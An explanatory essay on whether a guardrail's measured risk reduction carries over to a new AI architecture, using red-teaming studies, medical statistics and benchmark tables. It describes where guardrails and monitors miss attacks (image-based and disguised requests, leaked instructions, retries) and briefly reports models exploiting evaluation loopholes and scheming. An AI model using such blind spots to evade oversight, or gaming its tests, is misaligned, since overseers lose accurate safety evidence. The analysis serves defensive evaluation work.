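# Transferring a measured risk reduction from one AI safety system to a new architecture

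## What a measured risk reduction says and what a projection adds

AI developers often describe a safety measure by the share of harm it prevents. They compare how often a system misbehaves with and without the measure, and report the reduction as a percentage. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) does this for a set of filters that Meta uses to protect AI agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The filters cut the success rate of attacks on the agents from 17.6% to 1.75%, a reduction of just over 90%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar example. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a training method called deliberative alignment can cut scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own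 aims) from over 10% to under 1%.

Both figures come from systems that somebody tested. A developer can also take the 90% reduction measured on one safety system and say that a new system, built differently, should cut the harm by about as much. This estimate is a projection, because the developer calculated it from results on the old design (the source system) without testing the new one (the target system). The projection depends on a transfer assumption, which is a statement about what stays the same between the two systems.

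Companies sometimes extend a safety record to a new system without any calculation. In February 2026 Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, began running its sixth-generation driving system with no human at the wheel. Waymo presented the system as the product of about 200 million driverless miles, according to Response.jp's *グーグル「ウェイモ」、第6世代自動運転システムで完全自律走行を開始* (2026). Those miles were driven with earlier hardware, and the new system has redesigned sensors and at most half as many cameras. The old record is probably relevant to the new system, but the mileage alone cannot show how relevant.

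### The basic quantities

This section uses two invented systems as an example. System A is an AI assistant with a guardrail, a component that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The developer tests System A by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed. Turning the guardrail on reduces this rate from 40% to 4%.

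The 40% is System A's baseline risk, the rate of harmful outcomes without the safety system. The 4% is its residual risk, the rate that remains with the safety system in place. Subtracting one from the other gives the absolute reduction, 36 percentage points. The relative reduction divides instead:

relative reduction = 1 − (residual risk ÷ baseline risk) = 1 − 4/40 = 90%

System B has a different design, and nobody has tested it. Its developer expects a 90% reduction because System A achieved one. (Carrying over the 90% and not the 36 points is itself a choice, and it changes the answer whenever B's baseline differs from A's.)

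Reliability engineers would describe System A by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety system fails on a random occasion when it is needed. System A needs its guardrail on the 40 attempts that would otherwise cause harm, and the guardrail misses 4 of them, so the probability is 10%, assuming the guardrail never causes harm itself. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) uses "residual risk" for almost exactly this quantity, the chance that a guardrail lets an output through, given that the output is harmful. The same test therefore gives System A a residual risk of 10% by that paper's definition and 4% by the one used here.

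All of these are rates, and a rate is only part of a risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A guardrail that stops 36 insulting replies but lets through 4 usable weapon recipes cuts the number of harmful replies by 90% but reduces the total harm very little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% of them reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore severity, so their results would not show this difference.

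### What a measured figure depends on

The percentage reported for LlamaFirewall applies to a specific set of attacks, agents and filters. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the filters over stored transcripts of ten language models working through AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks, and counted an attack as defended if a filter flagged it. All the attacks were of one type, in which a malicious instruction arrives inside the output of a tool, and the researchers describe them as a narrow class. Since the transcripts already existed, no attacker could react to the filters. A small classifier that looks for known attack phrasing cut successful attacks by 57%, a larger model that reads the agent's reasoning cut them by 84%, and the two together cut them by more than 90%. The pair also lowered the share of tasks that the agents completed, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

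Changing the underlying model can eliminate a risk reduction or turn it into an increase. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that prompts asking for verification had no measurable effect on some model designs and raised the failure rate by 135% on others.

Someone also has to choose the attempts and decide which ones succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. An attack success rate on those ten, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about safety.

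The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, often another AI model, also makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce harmful output on exactly half of all attempts, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured attack success rates can still be 46% and 60%, because accuracy combines two kinds of error, and the mix can differ from one system to another. If the judge catches 76% of one system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other, the rate is 0.60. False alarms dominate when harmful replies are rare. With a judge that wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies, a system that never did anything harmful would have a measured rate of 4%, the same as System A's residual risk.

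Attacker effort may matter most. An earlier study gave Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, one try at each of those 160 prompts and recorded a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave it 50 tries per prompt at a very random setting, counted a prompt as a success if any try worked, and got 83%. The judges and settings also differed, so the extra tries may not explain the whole gap. If each attempt on System A has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker succeeds 34% of the time with ten tries and 87% of the time with fifty. With the guardrail off, at least one of fifty tries would almost surely succeed, so a 90% reduction per attempt becomes a 13% reduction for an attacker who tries fifty times. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests fail however often an attacker repeats them, so the reduction would probably shrink less than this. Still, Clymer,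 Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Cases* that test results may not hold if evaluators put less effort into getting around the safeguards than users collectively do after release.

Risk reductions can also vary by place, at least for systems that act in the physical world. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives city figures that range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. A San Francisco official who relied on the overall figure would have expected nearly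 twice the reduction that the institute measured there. These figures all come from one company's cars, and the comparison does not involve a change of design.

### Three claims about System B

People who quote the 90% for System B may mean that B's residual risk is low, that B's safety component cuts risk by 90%, or that B is no worse than A. One of these claims could be true while another is false. The table below shows some hypothetical test results for B, with 1% as the highest acceptable residual risk.

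| B's baseline risk | B's residual risk | Residual risk low (1% or less)? | Component cuts risk by 90%? | No worse than A (4%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | No | Yes | No |
| 40% | 4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 0.9% | Yes | No (70%) | Yes |

To show that B's residual risk is low, a developer needs a limit set in advance and a measurement of B with its safety component on, under conditions like those of real use. The developer does not need B's baseline. Clymer and colleagues build their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, around a claim of this kind. The developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, for a specified system, setting and period. A percentage reduction measured on another system does not give the developer that threshold or the probability of a catastrophe for the specified system,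 setting and period.

To support the claim that B's component cuts risk by 90%, B must be measured with the component off and again with it on, with everything else held fixed. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports such a comparison for mental-health support AI. In one set of results, switching the safety architecture on lowered the upper end of the 95% credible interval for outright failure (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, according to the analysis) from 5.5% to 0.7%. It also roughly doubled the odds of a better score for rapport with the user. Nobody could have inferred the effect on rapport from another system's reduction in failures.

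To show that System B is no worse than System A, the developer has to run both on the same attempts, with the same number of tries, a judge whose errors on each system are known, and an agreed margin for what counts as worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through such a comparison for the evaluation of tenders. On 200 synthetic cases, a human working with an AI system had an inconsistency rate 0.2% lower than two humans had. A gap that small supports "no worse" much better than it supports "better", but the researchers could measure it because they had results for both arrangements. Even if System B matches System A, that is not reassuring if System A's 4% was already too high.

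### Why developers project

Despite these problems, developers may still need projections because they often have no measurement to use instead. Good tests take time and have become harder to run. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

In other cases there is nothing to test yet. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI", a model that would predict whether another AI system's action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains its researchers' case for the design, which is a mathematical argument that training is extremely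 unlikely to produce a dangerous system under stated conditions, rather than a percentage taken from another system. A funder who wants to know today how much harm the guardrail will prevent can get only a projection. Outside observers of the large AI companies are sometimes in a similar position. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, found that the companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying them in advance.

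Some decisions also have to be made before conclusive data are available. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

### A planning estimate and evidence for deployment

Road engineers have projected risk reductions for decades. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), they compare crashes before and after an improvement at some sites, turn the change into a multiplier, and use it to estimate crashes at a site where the improvement has not been built yet. For rumble strips along the centre of a two-lane road, FHWA's *Crash Reduction Factors* gives an expected reduction of 14% for all crashes and 55% for head-on crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation presents these multipliers as a way to identify possible improvements and decide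 which ones to carry out. That seems sensible, because an agency with a fixed budget has to rank its options before it builds anything.

However, this comparison makes the AI projection look better supported than it is. A highway agency uses the same rumble strip on another road, while the developer of System B applies a percentage measured on one safety system to a different system.

Even so, the 90% figure can be a reasonable planning estimate for System B. It can help the developer choose between designs, set a budget and work out how many attempts a useful test will need. If the estimate is wrong, the developer loses some time and money, and the test reveals the mistake. But if the developer uses the same estimate to justify deployment, the mistake may not be discovered until it harms people.

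Feakins and colleagues fairly criticise AI developers for relying too heavily on tests at the point of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with testing as one step among many. On that view, what the developer learned from System A belongs in the safety case for System B, as a reason for choosing one design over another. But the definition of a safety case they use concerns a system that is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", and here that system is B. Its developer can reasonably write "90%, projected" in a budget request, but before release an independent test of B has to replace that figure with a measured one.

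## How the projected figure is calculated

To project A's result onto B, a developer measures the guardrail's effect on A and chooses a scale for expressing it, such as a percentage reduction or a difference in percentage points. The developer then assumes the effect will be the same for B on that scale and applies it to B's baseline risk. Choosing the scale is the hard part, because A's test results fit every scale equally well and so cannot show on which one the effect will stay the same.

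Suppose that B's guardrail is unfinished and the developer can test B only without it. Harm follows from 70% of attempts, compared with 40% on A. (The 70% already leaves out requests that B's underlying model refuses by itself.)

### One measurement, four projections

The guardrail lowered A's risk from 40% to 4%. The usual projection keeps the relative reduction constant. A's residual risk is a tenth of its baseline, so B's should be a tenth of its 70% baseline, or 7%.

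The developer could instead keep the absolute reduction of 36 percentage points constant, which would lower B's risk from 70% to 34%. Another option is to keep the relative increase in safe outcomes constant. The guardrail raised the share of safe outcomes on A from 60% to 96%, a factor of 1.6. B starts with 30% safe outcomes, so the same factor would raise its share to 48% and leave a residual risk of 52%.

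Statisticians often use a fourth scale, the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A's guardrail lowered the odds of harm from 40/60 to 4/96, multiplying them by 0.0625. B's odds without a guardrail are 70/30, or 2.33. Multiplying these by 0.0625 gives 0.146, which corresponds to a risk of 0.146 ÷ 1.146, or 12.7%.

| Assumed constant | Value measured on A | B's residual risk from a 70% baseline | B's residual risk from a 10% baseline |
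|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 90% | 7% | 1% |
| Odds ratio | 0.0625 | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Absolute reduction | 36 points | 34% | −26% (impossible) |
| Ratio of safe outcomes | 1.6 | 52% | −44% (impossible) |

The developer would expect 70 harmful outcomes in 1,000 attempts on B using one scale and 520 using another. If B's baseline were 40%, like A's, all four calculations would give 4%, but a new architecture may well have a different baseline.

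With a baseline of 10%, two of the scales give impossible results. Subtracting 36 points from 10% gives -26%, and multiplying 90% safe outcomes by 1.6 gives 144%. With A's figures, a constant absolute reduction is impossible for any baseline below 36%, and a constant ratio of safe outcomes is impossible for any baseline below 37.5%. The relative scale has the same problem with measures that increase risk. Verification prompts raised failures by 135% on some model designs, and applying that increase to a design that already fails half the time gives a projected failure rate of 117.5%. This check can rule out a scale for a particular baseline, but passing it is no evidence that the scale is right.

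The scale also determines how much an error in B's baseline affects the projection. If the true baseline is between 60% and 80%, the projection ranges from 6% to 8% with a constant relative reduction, from 24% to 44% with a constant absolute reduction, and from 36% to 68% with a constant ratio of safe outcomes. The narrow range for the relative reduction doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the reduction carries over at all.

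### Which scale the mechanism supports

Doctors face the same problem when they use a clinical trial to predict how a treatment will affect a patient whose risk differs from that of the trial's participants. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) that the choice of scale should be based on how the treatment works. Their title comes from a 1958 paper by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps, who recommended counting harmful outcomes when a treatment reduces risk and safe outcomes when it increases risk.

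One of their examples is penicillin, which can prevent rheumatic fever in patients with a bacterial throat infection. Suppose it works only against susceptible strains of the bacteria. If these strains are equally common in two populations, penicillin prevents the same share of cases (the relative reduction) in both, even if rheumatic fever is much more common in one. This holds only if penicillin never causes rheumatic fever and having a susceptible strain is unrelated to the patient's risk without treatment.

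A guardrail that checks outputs works in a similar way, since it can only block a harmful output that the model has already produced. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, prove the general result for a treatment that never harms anyone. Within a group of similar people, the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it equals one minus the chance that the treatment saves a person who would otherwise have been harmed. For a guardrail, this ratio is the share of harmful outputs it misses, which is 10% on A. The familiar projection of 7% therefore has a basis in how the guardrail works.

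However, the projected 7% is justified only if the guardrail catches the same share of harmful outputs on B as on A, and B's higher baseline is a reason to doubt this. B may produce more harmful outputs because it complies with disguised requests that A's model refused, and those may also be harder for a guardrail to recognise. Suppose 40 of B's 70 harmful outputs per 100 attempts resemble A's, and the guardrail misses 10% of these but half of the other 30. B's residual risk is then 4% + 15% = 19%, and the relative reduction is 73%.

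Other safety measures work in ways that fit other scales. A filter might block one well-known attack that makes up 36% of attempts and always succeeds without the filter. If that is true on both systems, the filter lowers each system's attack success rate by 36 percentage points, leaving B at 34%.

Closing a security hole can multiply the share of safe outcomes by the same factor on both systems. Suppose 37.5% of attempts succeed through an unprotected tool on either system, and other routes independently succeed in 4% of attempts on A and 52% on B. Protecting the tool leaves only the other routes, so the total risk falls from 40% to 4% on A and from 70% to 52% on B. The share of safe outcomes rises by a factor of 1.6 on both. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this pattern implausible for most medicines, because it would mean that nothing except the medicine could have prevented the disease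 in the patients it helps. They suggest evolution as one possible explanation, since humans and bacteria evolved in a world without penicillin. AI systems have no comparable history, and engineers routinely close security holes. A developer therefore can't simply adopt medicine's preference for relative reductions.

A constant odds ratio fits a logistic model, in which the safety measure shifts a score by a fixed amount and the score determines the probability of harm. Training that makes a model generally less willing to comply might work roughly like this. But Huitfeldt and colleagues show that matching two populations on everything that determines how individuals respond to a treatment does not, in general, make the odds ratio equal in both. To guarantee an equal odds ratio, a researcher has to match them on enough causes of the outcome to make every other scale constant as well.

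For measures that increase risk, Colnet and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived. The game raises the death rate by 16.7 percentage points in a population where nobody would otherwise have died, and by 6.7 points in one where 60% would have died anyway. In both populations, the survival rate with the game is 5/6 of the rate without it.

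Using the wrong scale can change a medical decision. Huitfeldt and colleagues discuss an Israeli study in which a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is 1% without the vaccine, multiplying by 3.2 gives a risk of 3.2% with it. Applying the study's ratio of the chances of avoiding myocarditis with and without the vaccine gives about 1.003%. They find the lower figure much more realistic because it fits the idea that a small, fixed share of people are susceptible to this side effect.

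### The medical evidence on constancy

Medical researchers have argued for decades about which scale is most stable in practice. The usual approach is to multiply a patient's baseline risk by a published relative risk. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) points out that this method and the assumption of a constant odds ratio both have only empirical support. It proposes a curved relationship in which patients at moderate risk benefit most.

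A stroke example from Colnet and colleagues is a favorable case for the relative scale. Drugs that lower blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in patients with a baseline risk of 20%. The absolute reduction was 0.6 points in the first group and 8 points in the second, so applying the 8-point reduction to the low-risk patients would give a negative risk.

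Doi and colleagues argued in *Controversy and Debate* (2020) that researchers should replace the relative risk with the odds ratio and use it to recalculate the risk for any baseline. Xiao and colleagues (2021) called this reasoning circular, because Doi's group had assumed a model with a constant odds ratio and then shown that the ratio carries over in that model. Xiao and colleagues also compared odds ratios and relative risks with baseline risks in 20,198 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials) and rejected the claim that odds ratios are portable. The objection about circularity also applies to a developer who assumes a constant 90% reduction and presents the resulting 7% as a finding about B.

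The absolute reduction seems to vary more between trials than the relative risk or odds ratio does. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) analysed 64,929 meta-analyses in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* using I², which estimates the share of variation between trials that is not due to chance. I² was noticeably higher for absolute reductions than for relative risks or odds ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably lower in only 10 to 15%. They warn that I² is uncertain, especially with few trials or rare events, and present their results only as supporting evidence.

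Colnet and colleagues nevertheless favour the absolute reduction, because they show that adjusting it for a new population may require data on fewer characteristics than adjusting measures on other scales. This makes it easier to adjust, even if it varies more without adjustment.

I think the evidence makes the relative reduction a sensible default for a measure that only removes harm, though a weak one.

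Even on that scale, Zhao and colleagues found that I² peaked at around 50% in the meta-analyses where it was above zero. Those meta-analyses also pool trials of the same or similar treatments, but B's guardrail may be more like a new drug.

### One guardrail on three benchmarks

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test of constancy for AI. The researchers trained small models to act as guardrails for AI agents. Just before an agent delivers its final reply, the guardrail reads the record of what the agent has done and blocks the reply if the record looks unsafe. The researchers tested it on one agent, OpenClaw running the language model GLM-5.1, with cases from three benchmarks. The ClawSafety cases cover harmful financial actions, the AgentHazard cases cover leaks of hidden instructions and tool descriptions, and the CIK-Bench cases cover private content and other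 dangerous material in replies.

For each guardrail, the table shows how many cases still ended in an unsafe reply and the relative reduction. The labels 4B and 0.8B give the sizes of the AgentDoG models in billions of parameters. Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard are existing guardrails that the researchers used for comparison.

| Guardrail | ClawSafety (16 cases) | AgentHazard (260 cases) | CIK-Bench (35 cases) |
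|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 109 | 33 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 3 (67%) | 70 (36%) | 15 (55%) |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 4 (56%) | 76 (30%) | 30 (9%) |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 4 (56%) | 109 (0%) | 14 (58%) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 7 (22%) | 109 (0%) | 32 (3%) |

The same 4B guardrail on the same agent cut attack success by a relative 67% on ClawSafety (from 56.25% to 18.75%) but by only 36% on AgentHazard (from 41.92% to 26.92%).

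Changing the scale would not have made the projection accurate. The actual number of unsafe replies was 70, but a developer who had only the ClawSafety result and AgentHazard's baseline would have expected about 36 with a constant relative reduction, 30 with a constant odds ratio and 11 or 12 with a constant absolute reduction. Holding the ratio of safe outcomes constant gives an impossible value.

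The difference between 67% and 36% could be due to chance, because ClawSafety has so few cases. If the guardrail missed 3 of 9 unsafe replies, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 7% to 70%, which includes its 64% miss rate on AgentHazard. Llama-Guard's results are much stronger evidence that block rates differ between benchmarks. It blocked 19 of 33 unsafe replies on CIK-Bench and none of 109 on AgentHazard, a gap far too large to be chance. A likely explanation is that Llama-Guard screens for harmful content, and a leaked tool description does not look harmful.

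Llama-Guard and the 4B guardrail look about equally good on CIK-Bench, but someone relying on that benchmark alone would not know that one of them does nothing against leaked instructions.

### Reweighting by type of attempt

If a guardrail's miss rate depends on the type of attempt, a developer can measure each type separately and recombine the results in the proportions that B will face. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a calculation is valid. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. For a guardrail, this transport formula becomes:

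residual risk on B = sum over all types of (residual risk for that type on A × that type's share of attempts on B)

Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of plain harmful requests and 30% of disguised ones, and assume for now that every attempt would succeed without it. If 90% of attempts are plain and 10% are disguised, the residual risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. With equal shares, the same guardrail leaves a residual risk of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%, about four times as high.

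In practice, the underlying model refuses some requests by itself, at a rate that depends on their type. Suppose A's model complies with 20% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones. If 90% of requests are plain and 10% are disguised, A's baseline risk is 26%. With the guardrail, its residual risk is about 2.6%, a reduction of 90%. B's model has better safety training and complies with only 2% of plain requests, but it still complies with 80% of disguised ones. With the same guardrail and mix of requests, B's baseline is 9.8% and its residual risk is about 2.4%. The relative reduction is only 75%, even though B is slightly safer than A and the guardrail catches the same share of each type.

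The percentage reduction for the whole system can change even if every part of the guardrail works as before. This follows from Colnet and colleagues' results, because the overall relative reduction is an average over types, weighted by the harm each type would cause without the guardrail.

### What the developer must know about B

To use the formula, the developer needs the mix of attempts that B will face with the guardrail on, which is hard to know before release. Logs from A may be a poor guide, because attackers react to guardrails. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula fails when the treatment affects the variable used for weighting. For example, if 10% of requests are disguised while the guardrail is off, but that share rises to 50% once it is on, the projected figure is 3.9% and the true figure is 15.5%.

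If B's underlying model differs from A's, the developer also needs to measure B's rate of harmful outcomes for each type with the guardrail off. This test doesn't require B's guardrail to be finished.

Every type of attempt that B will face must also have occurred in A's tests, a condition Colnet and colleagues call overlap. Kumar and colleagues sorted their attacks into direct requests, obfuscated requests and prompt injections, which try to override the system's instructions. They also added very long prompts, because many guardrails can process only a limited amount of text, for example 4,096 tokens (word fragments). If A accepted only short prompts and B accepts long ones, A's tests provide no miss rate for the long ones, so the developer can project a figure only for short prompts.

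The types must also mean the same thing on both systems. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers record language skills instead of age, although age is what affects people's response. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level. The label "disguised" could have a similar problem. Suppose that 80% of the disguised requests in A's tests were crude, with a miss rate of 20%, and the rest were skilful, with a miss rate of 70%. The overall miss rate is then the 30% used above. If 80% of B's disguised requests are skilful, the miss rate for the same label is 60%.

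The most demanding condition is that the guardrail's miss rate for each type is the same on B. Pearl and Bareinboim represent each possible difference between two populations as a marker on a diagram of causes and effects. Where there is no marker, the researcher assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. In the Los Angeles example, the outcome has no marker because people of the same age are assumed to respond alike. If researchers must mark every variable, they have no reason to believe that the populations share any mechanism, and they can't transfer a result from one to the other.

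For a new safety architecture, the marker belongs on the outcome. The formula can correct for a different mix of attempts, but if B's guardrail works differently, the miss rates measured on A are for a different guardrail. A developer who keeps the guardrail and replaces only the underlying model has a better case for reweighting, provided the new model's harmful outputs resemble the old model's in the features the guardrail uses to detect them.

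### Multiplying the effects of layers

Some projections combine several safety layers. Suppose B will have two guardrails, each of which missed 10% of harmful outputs in separate tests. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful outputs (10% × 10%) will get past both, and the developer can project a 99% reduction.

If the errors are correlated, the joint miss rate is higher. For two layers with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their errors, it is:

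joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. If both layers miss exactly the same outputs, the correlation is 1 and the joint miss rate is 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. With B's baseline of 70%, the residual risk is 0.7%, about 3.9% or 7%. (Layers that tend to catch each other's misses have a negative correlation and can do better than 1%.)

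Some correlation is likely even if nobody copied one layer from the other, because some attempts are hard for every guardrail. For example, two guardrails might each miss 1% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones, with independent errors within each type. If 90% of requests are plain and 10% are disguised, each guardrail misses 3.9% overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.15%. But both guardrails miss 0.01% of the plain requests and 9% of the disguised ones, so the actual joint rate is 0.91%, about six times as high.

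The two LlamaFirewall filters show a milder version of this. Separately, they let through 43% and 16% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If their errors were independent, the pair would let through about 7%, and attack success would fall from 17.6% to 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.17. Multiplying the two filters' rates would have given a fairly good estimate here, perhaps because they look for different signs of an attack.

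Layers that act at the same point can miss the same harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail that checks the final reply cannot undo harm the agent has already caused, for example by deleting a file. A second guardrail at that point could not undo it either. They recommend adding selective checks when the agent uses a tool, limits on its permissions, and human approval for high-risk actions. Errors in these layers are probably less correlated, but the study did not measure the combination.

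A developer can measure the correlation between the two layers' misses by running both layers on the same attempts and counting the ones that both miss, as Anthropic has done with its own classifiers. The separate miss rates are not enough, because if each layer misses 10% of attempts, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The result applies only to the attacks in the test. Multiplying the two miss rates means assuming that attempts that get past both layers are rare, but an attacker who can keep trying will look for them.

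## How much of the reduction the safety component produced

A system with a guardrail can refuse a harmful request because the guardrail blocks it or because the underlying model was trained to decline. Some systems have more layers. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with safety classifiers around the model and offline detection of misuse. Published safety figures usually give the total effect without separating the guardrail's part from the model's.

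The 90% for System A avoids this problem because it compares the same model with the guardrail off and on. But the developer might instead advertise that A handles 96 of 100 attempts safely. A's model handles 60 of those without the guardrail, and the developer moves only the guardrail to System B, whose own model handles 30 of 100. B will handle 93 safely if the guardrail works as well as it did on A, but only 30 if it catches nothing.

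### Counting blocks and refusals separately

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They placed WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two open models that accept both text and images. WildGuard checks each request and either blocks it or passes it on unchanged. They sent 100 harmful prompts for each combination of model and type of attack. Some prompts presented the request as an image, and others used text to disguise it as a coding or logic exercise.

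When WildGuard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. The researchers could therefore count the guardrail's blocks by looking for exact copies of that message. An AI judge then identified the model's own refusals among the remaining replies. No prompt can appear in both counts, and anyone who has stored the replies can do the calculation without running the test again:

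guardrail's share = guardrail's blocks ÷ (guardrail's blocks + model's refusals)

With InternVL3 and the coding disguise, for example, 28 blocks and 34 refusals give a share of 28/62, or 45%. The table shows the results per 100 prompts.

| What WildGuard could read | Guardrail's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the request, which arrived as an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% | 7% (InternVL3), 59% (Pixtral) |
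| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

An attacker can choose to send an image or disguised text. The 99% result cannot occur in deployment, because a real attacker would not send the original request along with the disguised one. In the realistic text tests, more of the refusals came from the model than from the guardrail.

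Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the data, which would normally call for caution. They then registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and both held. When they repeated the disguised-text tests, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 prompts as sent and 98 when given the original requests. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, but both models are fairly small (8 and 12 billion parameters), and the researchers warn against applying their specific numbers elsewhere.

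### Guardrails that never receive the request

The researchers also compared WildGuard with two other guardrails on undisguised requests, sent either as text or as images. When the requests arrived as text, WildGuard blocked 100 of 100 and Llama Guard 3, another text-only guardrail, blocked 81. When the same requests arrived as images, neither blocked any. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images. This is not poor judgement about images, since neither guardrail ever received one. GuardReasoner-VL, which does read images, blocked 98 or 99 of the harmful ones. (It also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in image form, and 81 of 100 that the benchmark's makers had picked for looking harmful.)

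This table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Guardrail | InternVL3, text | InternVL3, images | Pixtral, text | Pixtral, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8% | 45% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 7% | 0% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

With WildGuard as the guardrail, 7% of image attacks succeeded against InternVL3 and 59% against Pixtral. WildGuard had no effect on image attacks against either model, so InternVL3's low rate came entirely from the model. A developer who had tested only InternVL3 might have expected about the same rate from Pixtral. GuardReasoner-VL's results carried over much better, with rates of 0% on InternVL3 and 2% on Pixtral, because the guardrail was what stopped the attacks.

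Llama Guard 3's results on text are harder to project from one model to another. Its block rate was the same on both models, at 81 of 100 requests, but attack success stayed at 5% on InternVL3 and fell from 45% to 9% on Pixtral. That is a relative reduction of 0% on InternVL3 and 80% on Pixtral. Five successful attacks on InternVL3 are too few to estimate the reduction there precisely. Still, InternVL3 refuses 96 of these requests without any guardrail, so nearly everything that Llama Guard 3 blocked there would have failed anyway.

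### Blocks that prevent nothing

This overlap between guardrail and model may be common. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions, which looks excellent by itself, but Gemma would have refused almost all of them anyway.

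The guardrail did far worse on the requests that the model failed to refuse. Among the indirect requests, it flagged 26% of those the model refused and only 4% of those the model answered, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio was lower for the other six monitors that Karne tested, but all seven caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Karne attributes this to the models and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm, and recommends reporting a monitor's catch rate on the requests that the model would actually answer. A catch rate from A is therefore most useful for a projection if the developer calculates it only on the kinds of requests that B's model answers.

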